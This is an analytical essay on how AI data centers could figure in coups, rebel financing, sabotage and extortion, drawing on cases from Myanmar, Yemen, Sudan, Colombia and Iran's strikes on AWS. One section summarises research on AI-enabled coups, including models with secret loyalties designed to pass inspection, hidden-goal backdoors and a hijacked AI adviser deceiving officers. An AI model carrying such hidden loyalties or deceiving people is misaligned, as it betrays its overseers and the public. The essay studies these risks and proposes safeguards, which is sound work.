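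A group that overthrows a government might want AI data centers to silence opponents, collect the income, or command AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials. Recent coups provide good evidence only for the first motive, and an AI campus is a poor target for it. To cut communications, soldiers have to reach phone companies and internet providers. The campus may serve hardly any local users, so closing it might not block any messages.

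That could change if people came to rely on AI models for news and advice. Plotters might then want to shut down the models or change their answers. But the machines and the company that runs them could easily be in another country. Myanmar's army had the same difficulty with Facebook, which it could block but not control. Facebook banned the army from its platform three weeks after the coup.

The best evidence on how revenue affects coups comes from oil. In theory, revenue could make coups more or less likely, because it makes the presidency more attractive to plotters but also gives the president more money to pay loyal officers. Nordvik (2014), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, noted that no earlier study had found any link between oil and coups. He separated onshore from offshore oil in 172 countries between 1900 and 2012, and found that onshore oil made coups more likely and offshore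 oil made them less likely. A study that combined the two could easily miss both effects.

The published version of *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (2019) tests this with changes in the oil price, which plotters can't set. These changes promoted coups in countries where most of the oil was onshore and prevented them where most of it was offshore. The study behind the VoxEU column on oil prices and armed conflict found a similar contrast between onshore and offshore oil. The two results support each other, but they are not fully independent because Nordvik co-wrote both studies.

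Nordvik thinks the likely explanation is the size of the army. A government with onshore oil wells has reason to build up its army, presumably because rebels can reach the wells, and a large army can turn against the ruler. Offshore oil brings in money without the same need for troops. On this reasoning, a data center is more like an offshore platform, since it occupies a small area and a modest guard can keep most intruders out. The Gulf campuses also need protection from missiles, but an air defense battery is of little use for occupying a capital.

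Resource wealth may also protect rulers. Brausmann and Grieg (2019) found that discoveries of giant oil and gas fields lowered an autocrat's risk of losing power. Both results could be true, because a ruler can promise his supporters a share of decades of income from a discovery, while a price rise brings money at once and may soon reverse. A data center's equipment lasts only a few years, so a ruler has much less future income from it to promise.

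Even if compute brought in as much money as oil, plotters who controlled the government could tax the owners instead of seizing the data centers. Myanmar's army took over profitable phone companies, including Mytel, which critics had accused of giving the army money outside the official budget. But the army also cut off most of the industry's customers to stay in power. The Norwegian company Telenor, which had 18 million subscribers in Myanmar, wrote off its business there within months of the coup and sold it in 2022 for about $105 million.

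No coup-maker is known to have seized computers to replace soldiers or officials, because no AI system could yet do most of their work. Such a system would have helped Myanmar's generals. The day after their coup, medical workers refused to work for the new government and started a national campaign of civil disobedience. A police team that tracked critics on Facebook told International Crisis Group that it had no technology to match accounts with home addresses, so it relied on informers and government records. The army had surveillance equipment but too few skilled people to use it on a large scale.

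### A coup without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free a coup leader from depending on other people. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need people to fight, govern and work for them. Those people can refuse illegal orders, and strikes can make a country ungovernable. If AI systems did the work, a leader would no longer have to earn anyone's loyalty, because developers could train the systems to obey him.

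Military AI that obeys the head of state might not look sinister at first, because he is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want it to follow his orders. Developers might train it to obey both him and the law without settling what it should do if the two conflict. During a war scare, the government might deploy it before anyone had fixed the problem. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stayed out of it.

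Even if the military insists on systems that obey only lawful orders, Forethought worries that an AI might have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its users while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation could pass it on until a later model ended up in military equipment. An inspection at the time of purchase might come too late, because the model would already have been designed to pass it.

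Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a certain signal appears. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say this deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that secretly inserting it into a major company's model would be very difficult. They are concerned about a time when AI does most of the research and few people see how a model is made.

A small group could also gain exclusive access to the best AI. Rising costs might leave only a few developers, and each might keep its most dangerous models private for good safety reasons. If AI then replaced most of their staff, perhaps only a few executives or officials would be able to use the leading system. They could use it to hack military equipment, design weapons or plan a campaign to weaken courts and elections. It could also help them work out how to get obedient AI systems into the army, or hide secret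 loyalties from less capable inspectors.

The table shows four ways in which Forethought thinks someone could get military force without soldiers, along with safeguards it proposes.

| Route to military force | What the plotter needs | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI that puts his orders above the law | Divide control of the weapons among many officers |
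| Secret loyalty | Military AI that secretly obeys him | Buy systems from several independent developers and inspect how they trained them |
| Hacking | Far better hacking tools than the defenders have | Use the same tools to repair important systems first |
| Secret build-up | Factories that can make weapons with almost no human workers | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |

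Another scenario needs no robots and closely resembles Singh's theory. If most officers relied on the same AI system for advice, plotters could hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. The system could be more useful to plotters than a television station because each officer would get the message from a source he trusted, perhaps with reasons tailored to him. Officers who talked to each other might discover the deception, however.

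### Executives and presidents rather than troops at the gate

In these scenarios, people with legitimate access are more dangerous than soldiers who storm a data center. Plotters have to win over the army within hours or days, probably much less time than they would need to get a captured data center working again. A raid would also warn everyone that something was wrong.

A company's chief executive already has staff who follow his instructions, and a president can demand access in the name of national security, so neither has to break into the building or its computers. In the formula for expected gain, retained output stays close to 1 because the engineers, electricity and customers remain. Misuse from inside may also have few consequences for them until someone discovers it.

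Fences and armed guards can't do much about this, because the guards work for the people who pose the threat. Forethought therefore says that security has to hold even against an AI company's most senior executives. For example, the company could require several people to approve any use of a model without its normal restrictions, and an independent record of each request could make misuse harder to hide. Different teams could control different stages of training. The company could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that others could check whether anyone had altered the weights.

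Palace coups offer a rough precedent. In Abu Dhabi in 1966, Oman in 1970, and Qatar in 1972 and 1995, a member of the ruling family overthrew the ruler. The new ruler already had allies inside the government and didn't have to conquer the oil fields to control their income. Some of these states now want to host large amounts of compute, and a relative who took power there would gain authority over the data centers in the same way. He would not necessarily get the weights of the foreign models running in them, or the model developers' cooperation.

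### How much weight the argument can bear

Forethought says these scenarios depend on AI that does not exist yet. In 2026, people still supervised the research that Anthropic and OpenAI said AI was doing, and no army had replaced its soldiers with robots. Software may also advance much faster than an army can buy and deploy new machines. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the dangerous abilities could arrive close together once AI speeds up its own development, leaving little time to write rules. Of their scenarios, faked advice to officers could probably happen soonest, because it requires a widely used adviser and a successful hack but no automated army.

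Another reason for doubt is that about three-quarters of the compute is in the United States, which has never had a successful coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced those soldiers, the past rate of coups would be a poor guide to the future.

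That reply is convincing about a fully automated army, but it doesn't show that a democracy would create one that a single person could command. Suppose a route to a coup needs four things: an automated force, a flaw in its controls, a leader willing to exploit the flaw and nobody able to stop him. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones are in place, the route has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding, or about 6%. With four independent routes at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. These numbers are invented, and the real routes are not independent, but the example shows how people who agree on the steps can still disagree widely about the danger.

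The proposed safeguards have weaknesses too. Forethought recommends putting limits in contracts between AI companies and governments, partly because a government can't change the terms on its own. However, a government that dislikes the terms can switch suppliers. When Anthropic refused to drop its ban on two military uses of Claude, the Pentagon excluded the company from defense work. Contract terms would restrain a government better if all the leading developers insisted on them.

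An AI-enabled coup might also depend on data centers. Some military robots could run on their own chips, but systems that planned operations or coordinated large forces might not. Loyal troops could then stop those systems by cutting the data centers' power or network cables, which would take no more technical skill than the soldiers in Yangon had. Forethought proposes giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation. Plotters would have to capture or disable the switch first, much as earlier plotters had to silence the radio station.

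## How armed groups could make money from captured computing equipment

Coup plotters may need a data center for only a few hours, but a rebel group has to pay its fighters for years. If it captured computing equipment, it could make money by selling the chips, running them, or taxing a company that stayed to operate them. It could also sell claims to equipment it hoped to capture later.

Nobody has reported an armed group capturing a large stock of AI chips, and few countries at war have many of them. Evidence on how a group could sell or run captured chips therefore comes from prices and smuggling cases. There is more direct evidence on taxing, because the Houthis, who took Yemen's capital in 2014 and govern much of the north, have collected money from phone companies for years.

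### Selling the chips

The more a good is worth per kilogram, the easier it is to smuggle. The table compares AI chips with four minerals. The oil, coltan and gold prices are approximate and date from around the end of 2025, and the diamond price is the average for world production in 2023. Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in electronics.

| Good | Price | Value per kilogram | Weight of $1 million worth |
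|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | $61 a barrel | $0.45 | 2,200 tonnes |
| Coltan (30% tantalum oxide) | $90 per pound of oxide | $60 | 17 tonnes |
| Server with eight Nvidia B200 chips | $489,000 | $3,300 | 310 kg |
| Single Nvidia H100 card | $27,000 | $22,500 | 44 kg |
| Gold | $4,300 an ounce | $138,000 | 7 kg |
| Rough diamonds | $114 a carat | $570,000 | 1.8 kg |

Oil and gold prices have moved a lot since then, but not enough to change the order. By weight, an H100 card is worth about a sixth as much as gold and almost 400 times as much as coltan. A pickup truck with a one-tonne payload could carry about $22 million worth of cards, or about $3 million worth of complete servers.

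A resource's usefulness to rebels depends partly on its value per kilogram and partly on whether it can keep producing income. Coltan is cheap and heavy, but UN experts estimated in 2024 that the M23 rebels in eastern Congo were collecting about $800,000 a month from the coltan trade around the town of Rubaya, where diggers keep producing more. A group that captured 1,000 H100 cards and sold them at half price would make $13.5 million, about as much as M23 would collect in 17 months at that rate, but the group would then have no more cards to sell.

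American export controls have created a black market in AI chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, many of them to China. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that didn't exist. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia.

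These cases include only smugglers who were caught. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The server price in the table is the price Chinese dealers were charging in July 2025, according to the Financial Times. It was about 50% higher than the price of similar servers in the United States.

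A militia would probably get much less. The smugglers in these cases generally bought new chips from ordinary suppliers, whom they deceived about the final buyer. Stolen chips would have no invoice or warranty, and the owner could circulate their serial numbers. A militia would also need a middleman to reach Chinese buyers, and the middleman could demand a large discount because the militia would have few alternatives.

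The premium on smuggled chips may not last, since it exists only because some buyers can't get the chips legally. In December 2025, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. The more chips Chinese companies can buy this way, the less they will pay a smuggler.

The largest campuses are also harder to loot than one might expect from the price of a single card. Their chips usually come on boards of eight or in liquid-cooled racks of 72. A rack of 72 weighs more than a tonne, and few buyers have a building that can power and cool it. Fighters could remove individual chips, but careless removal can ruin them, and chips made for these boards don't fit ordinary computers.

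### Running the chips

A group that kept the chips could use them to mine cryptocurrency, which needs no customers. Miners' computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer receives new coins at a digital address. Miners don't have to sign contracts or give their names, so sanctions would be a problem only when the group wanted to spend the money.

AI chips earn little from mining cryptocurrency. Specialized machines do nearly all Bitcoin mining, and an H100 competing with them would earn a small fraction of a cent a day. Mining ended in 2022 on Ethereum, which had been the most profitable currency to mine with graphics chips. The currencies that can still be mined with them pay roughly $1 a day or less for a high-end chip.

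Renting out the same chip for AI work would bring in far more. At $2 an hour, about the going rate in 2025, an H100 rented all day earns $48, and rents have risen since. But customers have to trust the seller with their data, and they need a fast, reliable connection. Some online marketplaces let small owners rent out a few chips for cryptocurrency, so a captor might find customers by hiding his identity. He would probably have to charge less, and the marketplace could remove him if it found out who he was.

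The next table compares these options for one H100. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the chip uses about 34 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $2 at $60 per megawatt-hour.

| Use | Income per chip | Income after electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | $1 a day at most | A loss of at least $1 a day |
| Renting out all day at $2 an hour | $48 a day | $46 a day |
| Renting out half the day at 50 cents an hour | $6 a day | $4 a day |
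| Selling at half price | $13,500 once | $13,500 once |

Mining cryptocurrency makes sense only if electricity is almost free. A captor who rented a chip to a few customers at a low price would need about nine years to earn what he could get immediately by selling it at half price, and the chip might not last that long. If he had to run it on diesel generators, electricity at perhaps 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $10 a day per chip, and he would lose money. Unless he can attract ordinary customers, he would be better off selling the chip.

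An armed group may already mine cryptocurrency on captured computers. An anonymous technical officer at YemenNet, a state internet provider, said the Houthis use its servers to mine Bitcoin and other currencies, according to Ynet's *Crypto networks fuel the Houthi war machine*. This single claim is weak evidence. Ordinary servers would earn almost nothing from mining Bitcoin, though they are better suited to some other currencies, such as Monero. The Houthis have a much better source of income in the same industry.

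### Taxing phone companies in Yemen

The Houthis get money from Yemen's telecommunications companies mostly by keeping them in business. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2022) describes how they charged illegal fees and deliberately issued short licenses, which left the companies unsure whether they could go on operating. Confidential sources said the Houthi-run ministry collected $13.2 million a year in renewal fees. With other charges, it took about $22 million a year from two operators, MTN and Sabafon.

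Some owners tried to take their companies out of Houthi reach. In 2020, shareholders with 80% of Sabafon moved its head office to Aden, in the area held by the internationally recognized government. MTN, a South African company, gave up its Yemeni business the next year. Neither could take the towers, cables and switches. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2025) found that the equipment of companies that had moved to Aden was now being run by businesses with the same names, under managers chosen by the Houthis.

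It is less clear who controls TeleYemen, which handles international connections. In 2021 the company denied that the Houthis had taken it over and said its managers had been in place since before the war. The government claimed to have moved TeleYemen's head office to Aden, but the managers in Sana'a did not recognize the transfer.

The UN panel's estimates for 2025 are larger but don't fit together well:

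- International calls bring in about $20 million a month, or $240 million a year.
- The whole sector, public and private, has revenue of about 150 billion rials, which the panel converts to $92 million.
- Yemen Mobile, in which a Houthi-controlled state company owns 59%, paid 26 billion rials in taxes in 2024, or about $16 million.

International calls can't earn more than the whole sector, and the exchange rate probably explains much of the discrepancy. The panel used the Aden rate of about 1,630 rials to the dollar, but Houthi areas use older banknotes, and a dollar there has cost only about 535 rials. At that rate, the sector's revenue would be about $280 million and Yemen Mobile's taxes about $49 million. International calls would still make up most of the sector's revenue, which seems too much for a country with millions of local phone users, so at least one of the estimates is probably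 wrong.

The Houthis also use the phone network to ask the whole population for money. Subscribers receive text messages inviting them to give 100 rials, about 19 cents at the Sana'a rate, to the missile and drone forces. A million such donations would raise only about $190,000. An engineer at a mobile company told The Media Line that his team sent the messages on military orders (*How Yemenis’ Pockets Became a Lifeline for Financing Cross-Border Wars*).

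Telecommunications are still a modest part of Houthi finances. Arab News' *How Yemen's Houthis finance their war and evade sanctions* gives estimates of more than $800 million a year from customs duties and up to $2 billion from domestic sales of oil and gas. The network is worth more to the Houthis than its revenue because they also use it for military communications and surveillance.

### Whether an AI campus would pay like a phone network

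The Houthis kept making money from Yemen's phone network because its customers could not easily leave. Someone in Sana'a needs a phone company with towers there, and foreign phone companies can't connect a call to that person without paying the company that serves them. The Houthis even collect international call revenue from people in government areas.

The Houthis also kept access to the workers and spare parts they needed. Local engineers continued to work, perhaps because they had few other job options. Many manufacturers sell phone equipment, so the Houthis could replace worn-out parts through smugglers. The government told UN investigators that it had seized many shipments but that dozens had got through.

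Houthi income has been less secure where it depended on foreigners who could refuse to deal with the Houthis. They stopped collecting fees from airlines flying over Yemen in April 2025, probably because the United States had designated them a terrorist organization. Officials at the central bank in Aden said that several banks planned to move from Sana'a because the designation affected their access to the international payment system.

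An AI campus with foreign customers would be more like an airline route than a phone network, because its customers could move to another site and its engineers abroad could stop helping. Its chips would also be harder to replace than phone equipment, since a smuggler could sell them to Chinese companies that pay above the usual price.

If the owner stayed, even a small tax could raise a lot of money. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year, so a group that took 1.6% of a similar income would match the $240 million estimate for Yemen's international calls. The owner might find paying the tax cheaper than abandoning billions of dollars of equipment. Snyder calls this kind of bargain joint extraction.

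The law is a serious obstacle to such a bargain. The French cement maker Lafarge paid the Islamic State and another armed group nearly $6 million to keep its plant in northern Syria running in 2013 and 2014. The plant made about $70 million in sales under the arrangement, but in 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in an American court and agreed to pay $778 million. A large cloud company would have more business to lose in the United States, so it would probably close the site rather than pay a group the US government had designated as terrorist. A local company with no American business might pay the group to keep the site open.

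A national data center for local banks, ministries and hospitals would be more like Yemen's phone companies, because its customers may have no other copy of their records and the law may forbid them to keep data abroad. Sudan had such a center, but the force that captured it is not known to have made money from it.

### The shutdown in Sudan

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have fought Sudan's army since April 15, 2023. On the first day of the war, they took control of the part of central Khartoum where the main phone companies had data centers. In December 2023, they announced that they had also taken a data center in southwestern Khartoum belonging to Sudatel, the partly state-owned company that runs the Sudani phone network.

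In an RSF video, people who said they worked at the center praised the group for protecting it. A speaker said the center held data from the interior ministry, the civil registry and several banks, according to Radio Dabanga's *RSF seize Sudan telecoms, data safety in question* (2023). Mohamed Hasan, an information technology expert, said that holding the building didn't necessarily let the RSF read the data. He estimated that about three-quarters of Sudan's public and private institutions used the center.

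In early February 2024, phone and internet service failed across most of Sudan. The reports give several starting dates:

- Traffic measurements show Sudani and MTN failing on the afternoon of Friday, February 2. The disruption began at about 4:15 p.m. local time, according to Global Voices.
- Sudan's telecommunications regulator said that the RSF had stopped work at the two companies' data centers on Saturday, February 3.
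- An appeal that allAfrica published says that RSF soldiers raided the three main companies' switches on February 4 and ordered engineers at gunpoint to cut all service.
- Four industry sources told Reuters that the shutdown began on February 5 and was complete two days later.

The measurements are the best evidence for when service failed, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or loyalty. Sudani and MTN had 53% and 21% of the internet market, according to the Internet Society (2024), so about three-quarters of the market was already affected on February 2. Zain, the third company, worked intermittently until at least February 5. The later dates may mark when Zain came under pressure and the shutdown finished spreading, rather than when it began. The measurements can't show when soldiers entered the buildings or whether they gave the order.

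An RSF source told Reuters that the group had nothing to do with the outages. Its legal adviser, Mohamed El Mukhtar, blamed technical failures and said the RSF had held the area since the war began and could have cut the networks on the first day, according to Radio Dabanga's *RSF denies being behind communication blackout in Sudan* (2024). He also called the regulator an ally of the army, which is a fair reason not to rely on the regulator's word alone.

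But Zain's managing director, Al-Fateh Erwa, also accused the RSF. He said it had ordered the main data center in Khartoum to close and wanted service in Darfur restored first. The industry sources in Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) gave the same motive. El Mukhtar's argument about the first day of the war is weak, because the long outage in Darfur, a western region that the RSF mostly controlled, gave the group a reason to act later.

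Sudani's recovery also suggests that the trouble started in Khartoum. The network partly returned on February 12, after its engineers set up a data center in army-held Port Sudan (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan’s internet partially restored*, 2024). The RSF very probably ordered the shutdown, though no public document proves it. It is less clear who caused the earlier outage in Darfur. Phone companies blamed damaged cables, fuel shortages and danger to repair crews, while *Internet Lifeline Sudan* (Lanfranchi, Yassien and Elmurtada, 2024) notes that others suspected sabotage by the army.

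The communications shutdown gave the RSF bargaining power in Sudan, where people depended on phones for payments. In Khartoum, people who exchanged bank transfers for cash charged up to 30%, according to Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*. But there is no sign that the RSF collected these fees or got a ransom from the phone companies, and a government source denied that anyone was negotiating with the group.

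The RSF's leverage over Sudatel's Sudani network weakened within ten days because the company could serve customers from another city. *Telcos Struggle to Restore Mobile Coverage Two Months After Internet Blackout* (Internet Society, 2024) reports that by April Sudatel was fully operational from Port Sudan, while MTN was still out. The shutdown also hurt people under RSF rule, since Khartoum stayed cut off after service returned in the east. The army recaptured the capital in 2025, so any income from data centers there would also have been short-lived.

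The Houthis had more time to build up an income, which required keeping the network running. The RSF wanted a concession, so it only needed to turn the network off. A captor would gain less leverage from shutting down an AI campus than the RSF did from shutting down Khartoum's switches, unless many people nearby depended on the campus and had no other site to use.

### Selling claims to future loot

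A rebel group can raise money from a resource before capturing it. A company pays the rebels or lends them equipment, and in return they promise it the right to a mine or oil field if they win. Ross calls such claims "booty futures." Selling them can give a weak group the means to capture the resource.

Laurent Kabila's rebellion in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, is a well-known example of rebels selling mining rights before taking power. In April 1997, about a month before he took the capital, the company American Mineral Fields signed agreements with his movement for copper, cobalt and zinc projects that press reports valued at up to $1 billion. Most of that was promised investment, not cash for weapons. The rebels had just captured the main mining region, so they could reach the ore but did not yet have the legal right they were selling. Kabila's government fell out with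 the company within a year, which shows the risk to buyers.

A claim to something rebels have yet to capture is worth less for chips than for ore, because chips lose value during the fighting and ore generally doesn't. As an invented example, suppose a mine and a data center campus would each be worth $100 million to a buyer today, and rebels have a 25% chance of capturing each in two years. At a discount rate of 10%, the claim to the mine is worth about $21 million. If the chips lose half their value by then and the campus runs at only 20% of its former output, the claim to the campus is worth about $2 million.

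Plans for future campuses would be even harder to sell. Future income is uncertain even for oil. In *Resource Rents, Governance, and Conflict*, Collier and Hoeffler found that past oil production predicted production ten years later better than reserves did. They explain that companies pay to prove reserves only where they expect it to be useful. An announced campus has no mineral deposit behind it, and its developer can build in another country.

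Rebels close to taking over a country could instead sell promises of land, electricity and permits, which don't become outdated as chips do. But the buyer would be betting that the rebels will become a recognized government, because few foreign companies would build there otherwise.

### How the money changes whom rebels recruit

Easy wealth can also change who joins a rebellion. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in 2005 that rebel leaders can't easily tell committed recruits from those who only want money. A poor group can offer little except promises, so people who don't believe in its cause tend to stay away. A group that can pay at once attracts opportunists, who may drive out the committed recruits.

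Collier and Hoeffler compare this to bad money driving out good. They infer that corrupt governments funded by resource wealth give people the most reason to rebel, but that the same wealth makes an idealistic rebellion least likely to survive. They caution that this hypothesis rests on theory and studies of particular rebel groups, and that nobody had yet tested it across countries.

If Weinstein is right, it matters whether fighters or leaders get the money first. A fighter can steal a loose chip and sell it himself, much as he could a diamond, so a captured warehouse of chips might attract looters. A tax on a phone company goes to the leaders who control the ministry, and they decide whether to spend it on wages, weapons or themselves. This may be one reason the Houthis have remained a disciplined ideological movement despite their large income, though they also had a cause and an organization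 before they captured the phone companies.

To rent out a data center's computing, a group would need network engineers, electricians and someone to find customers, but few additional fighters. It might hire these people or force them to work. RSF soldiers reportedly ordered engineers in Khartoum at gunpoint to cut service, but not to run a business. Since so few people would handle the money, the leaders could keep most of it and would have less need to share it with their soldiers than a warlord whose men dig for diamonds.

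## Sabotage and extortion through power, water and fiber links

An armed group can hurt a data center's owner without capturing the data center. Data centers get electricity through substations and power lines, often need water for cooling, and send results to customers through optical fiber. Much of this equipment lies outside the fence, which could make a data center obstructable in Ross's sense, like the oil that rebels in Colombia have blocked for decades.

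### The Caño Limón pipeline

The Caño Limón–Coveñas pipeline runs nearly 500 miles from an oil field near the Venezuelan border to Colombia's Caribbean coast. Left-wing guerrillas, mainly the National Liberation Army (ELN), have bombed it since it opened in 1986. GAO's *Security Assistance* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 170 attacks in 2001. Those attacks shut the pipeline for more than 200 days and cost the Colombian government about $500 million in revenue, or $2.9 million per attack.

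The state oil company, Ecopetrol, gave a similar average of $3 million per attack for the 1990s, according to the CIA's *Rising Guerrilla Violence in Colombia's Oil Sector Impeding US Interests* (1998). That figure covers the companies' losses rather than the government's. Only about $180,000 of it was for cleanup and repair, and nearly all the rest was for oil the companies couldn't produce while the pipeline was shut.

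Attacks fell to 41 in 2002 and 17 in 2004, as Colombia sent more troops and the United States paid for helicopters and training. But the guerrillas also began to attack the power lines that supplied the oil field. Occidental Petroleum, the American company that ran the field, generated only half of the electricity it used. GAO reports 23 attacks on the grid in 2003, and Occidental estimated that these attacks cost $117 million in lost production between 2002 and July 2005.

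A second route eventually protected the oil better than soldiers had. Guerrillas attacked the pipeline 89 times in 2018 without affecting exports or production at the field, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Colombia’s Cano Limon Oil Pipeline Hit by Bomb Attacks* (2019). By then Ecopetrol could send the crude to the same port through two other pipelines, though Argus Media notes that this cost more.

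Bombing a pipeline earns the bombers nothing, but companies may pay them to stop. An official of an American company said in 1997 that Colombian guerrillas demanded protection money equal to 10% of a foreign firm's investment. The Colombian military claimed that this brought in $140 million a year. The companies denied paying, though they admitted to the CIA's sources that subcontractors might have done so without their knowledge. Mapping Militants estimates that the ELN alone took in $309 million in 1998, including $84 million from ransoms. Neither total is reliable, because the military had a reason to exaggerate and the guerrillas published no accounts.

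Contractors building the pipeline for the German company Mannesmann in the 1980s reportedly paid the ELN about $4 million to free four kidnapped engineers. Amazon Watch, a campaign group, says such payments allowed the nearly defeated ELN to rearm. Three decades later, Colombian prosecutors investigated whether managers at the construction company SICIM had paid the ELN $240,000 to let the company build part of another pipeline (Daniels, 2015, *Multinational oil company in trouble over alleged payments to ELN*).

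Most oil companies stayed because they had already spent billions of dollars on fields that were cheap to run, but they stopped looking for new ones. By 1998, exploration in Colombia was at its lowest level in twenty years.

### How long a campus can manage without its links

The table compares the pipeline with the links a large campus depends on. The data center entries are typical values, and individual sites vary widely.

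| Link | What can replace it | How long the replacement lasts | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pipeline | Stored oil or a second pipeline | Days or weeks from storage; indefinitely with a second route | Up to 8 days in the mountains |
| Power lines | Another line, batteries or generators | Minutes on batteries, then often a day or more on stored fuel | Usually days |
| Large transformers | Spare units | Indefinitely, if there are enough | Weeks to repair; often over a year for a new one |
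| Cooling water | Storage tanks or a second source | Hours to days from storage | Usually hours to days |
| Fiber cables | Cables on other routes | Indefinitely, sometimes at lower speed | Hours to days on land; weeks or months at sea |

Batteries keep a data center running for the few minutes its generators take to start. The generators can then run for as long as fuel arrives, but a one-gigawatt campus would burn about 6 million liters of diesel a day, or some 200 tanker loads. Some developers therefore don't buy full backup for computers used in training. A training job regularly saves its progress, so in a power failure developers lose the work done since the last save and the time spent waiting for power. They have more reason to protect inference, because users notice at once when it stops.

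Some campuses cool their equipment by evaporating water and need a constant supply, while others circulate the same water in a closed loop. A loss of cooling usually stops the servers without ruining them, because chips slow down or shut off when they overheat.

Fiber is the easiest link to duplicate. When several undersea cables broke in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic, and some customers had slower connections. The cause was more likely a passing ship's anchor than sabotage.

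Grid operators can also keep power flowing despite extensive damage. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Repairs took about a month and the damage exceeded $15 million, but operators rerouted power and Silicon Valley had no major blackout. Nobody claimed responsibility or demanded money, and the police never charged anyone. A gigawatt campus would be harder to supply by another route, since few power lines have that much spare capacity.

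An outage at a campus would also cost far more than one on the Colombian pipeline. An oil company can later sell the oil it leaves in the ground, but a data center can't recover lost computing time. SpaceX's AI business was earning roughly $18 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, eight days without power would cost a one-gigawatt campus about $395 million, roughly 130 times the cost of an average attack on the pipeline.

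But the attackers in Colombia had unusual advantages. The pipeline crosses hundreds of miles of country where the guerrillas lived, and prosecutors arrested only three people for attacking it between 1986 and 2001. The local links of an American campus are much shorter and lie in places with working police and no insurgency. Power lines and fiber that are physically easy to block can still be fairly safe if few people nearby want to block them.

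### What extortion needs besides damage

A saboteur only has to cause damage, while an extortionist also has to convince the victim that payment will prevent it and needs a safe way to collect the money.

Suppose an outage would cost a data center campus $400 million. The owner thinks the chance of an outage is 30% if it refuses to pay an extortionist and 5% if it pays. Paying would reduce its expected loss by (0.30 − 0.05) × $400 million, or $100 million, so it might pay up to that amount. If it thinks an outage is just as likely after payment, it has no reason to pay anything.

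The ELN could make a believable promise because it stayed in the same areas for decades and would want to be paid again. It could also collect money locally with little risk of arrest. Someone who anonymously threatened a campus in Ohio would have neither advantage. Cryptocurrency might let him collect the money safely, but the owner would still not know whether he could carry out the threat or whether he would stop after one payment.

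Hackers who encrypt a victim's files can sell the victim the key that unlocks them. On June 20, 2024, a group called Brain Cipher encrypted files at Indonesia's temporary national data center in Surabaya and demanded $8 million. The attack disrupted more than 200 government agencies and caused long lines at airport immigration desks. Officials told parliament that 98% of the center's data had no backup.

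The government refused to pay anyway. In early July, Brain Cipher apologized and released the key for free, and a senior official at the communications ministry resigned. The hackers had done a great deal of harm and, as far as anyone knows, earned nothing. A company with good backups would have had even less reason to pay. Someone who wrecks a transformer has even less leverage, because he can't offer to undo the damage.

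### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware.

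AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a data center at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in Dubai), causing sparks and fire, 404 Media reported. AWS confirmed the drone strikes by March 3, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged more equipment.

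Cloud companies prepare for local failures by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers that can take over from each other. The AWS region in the Emirates had three. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that Iran disabled two of them at once, so backup plans that relied on other zones in the region failed. The third zone kept working, but some of its services depended on the damaged ones. About 60 AWS services went down, and Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

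It was unclear at first whether Iran had aimed at Amazon. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did computing for the US military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this, since cloud companies rarely disclose which customers use which building. The Guards' explanation also doesn't cover the strikes on the two sites in the Emirates, which were the ones drones hit directly.

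The damage got worse in April, when disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain data center, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

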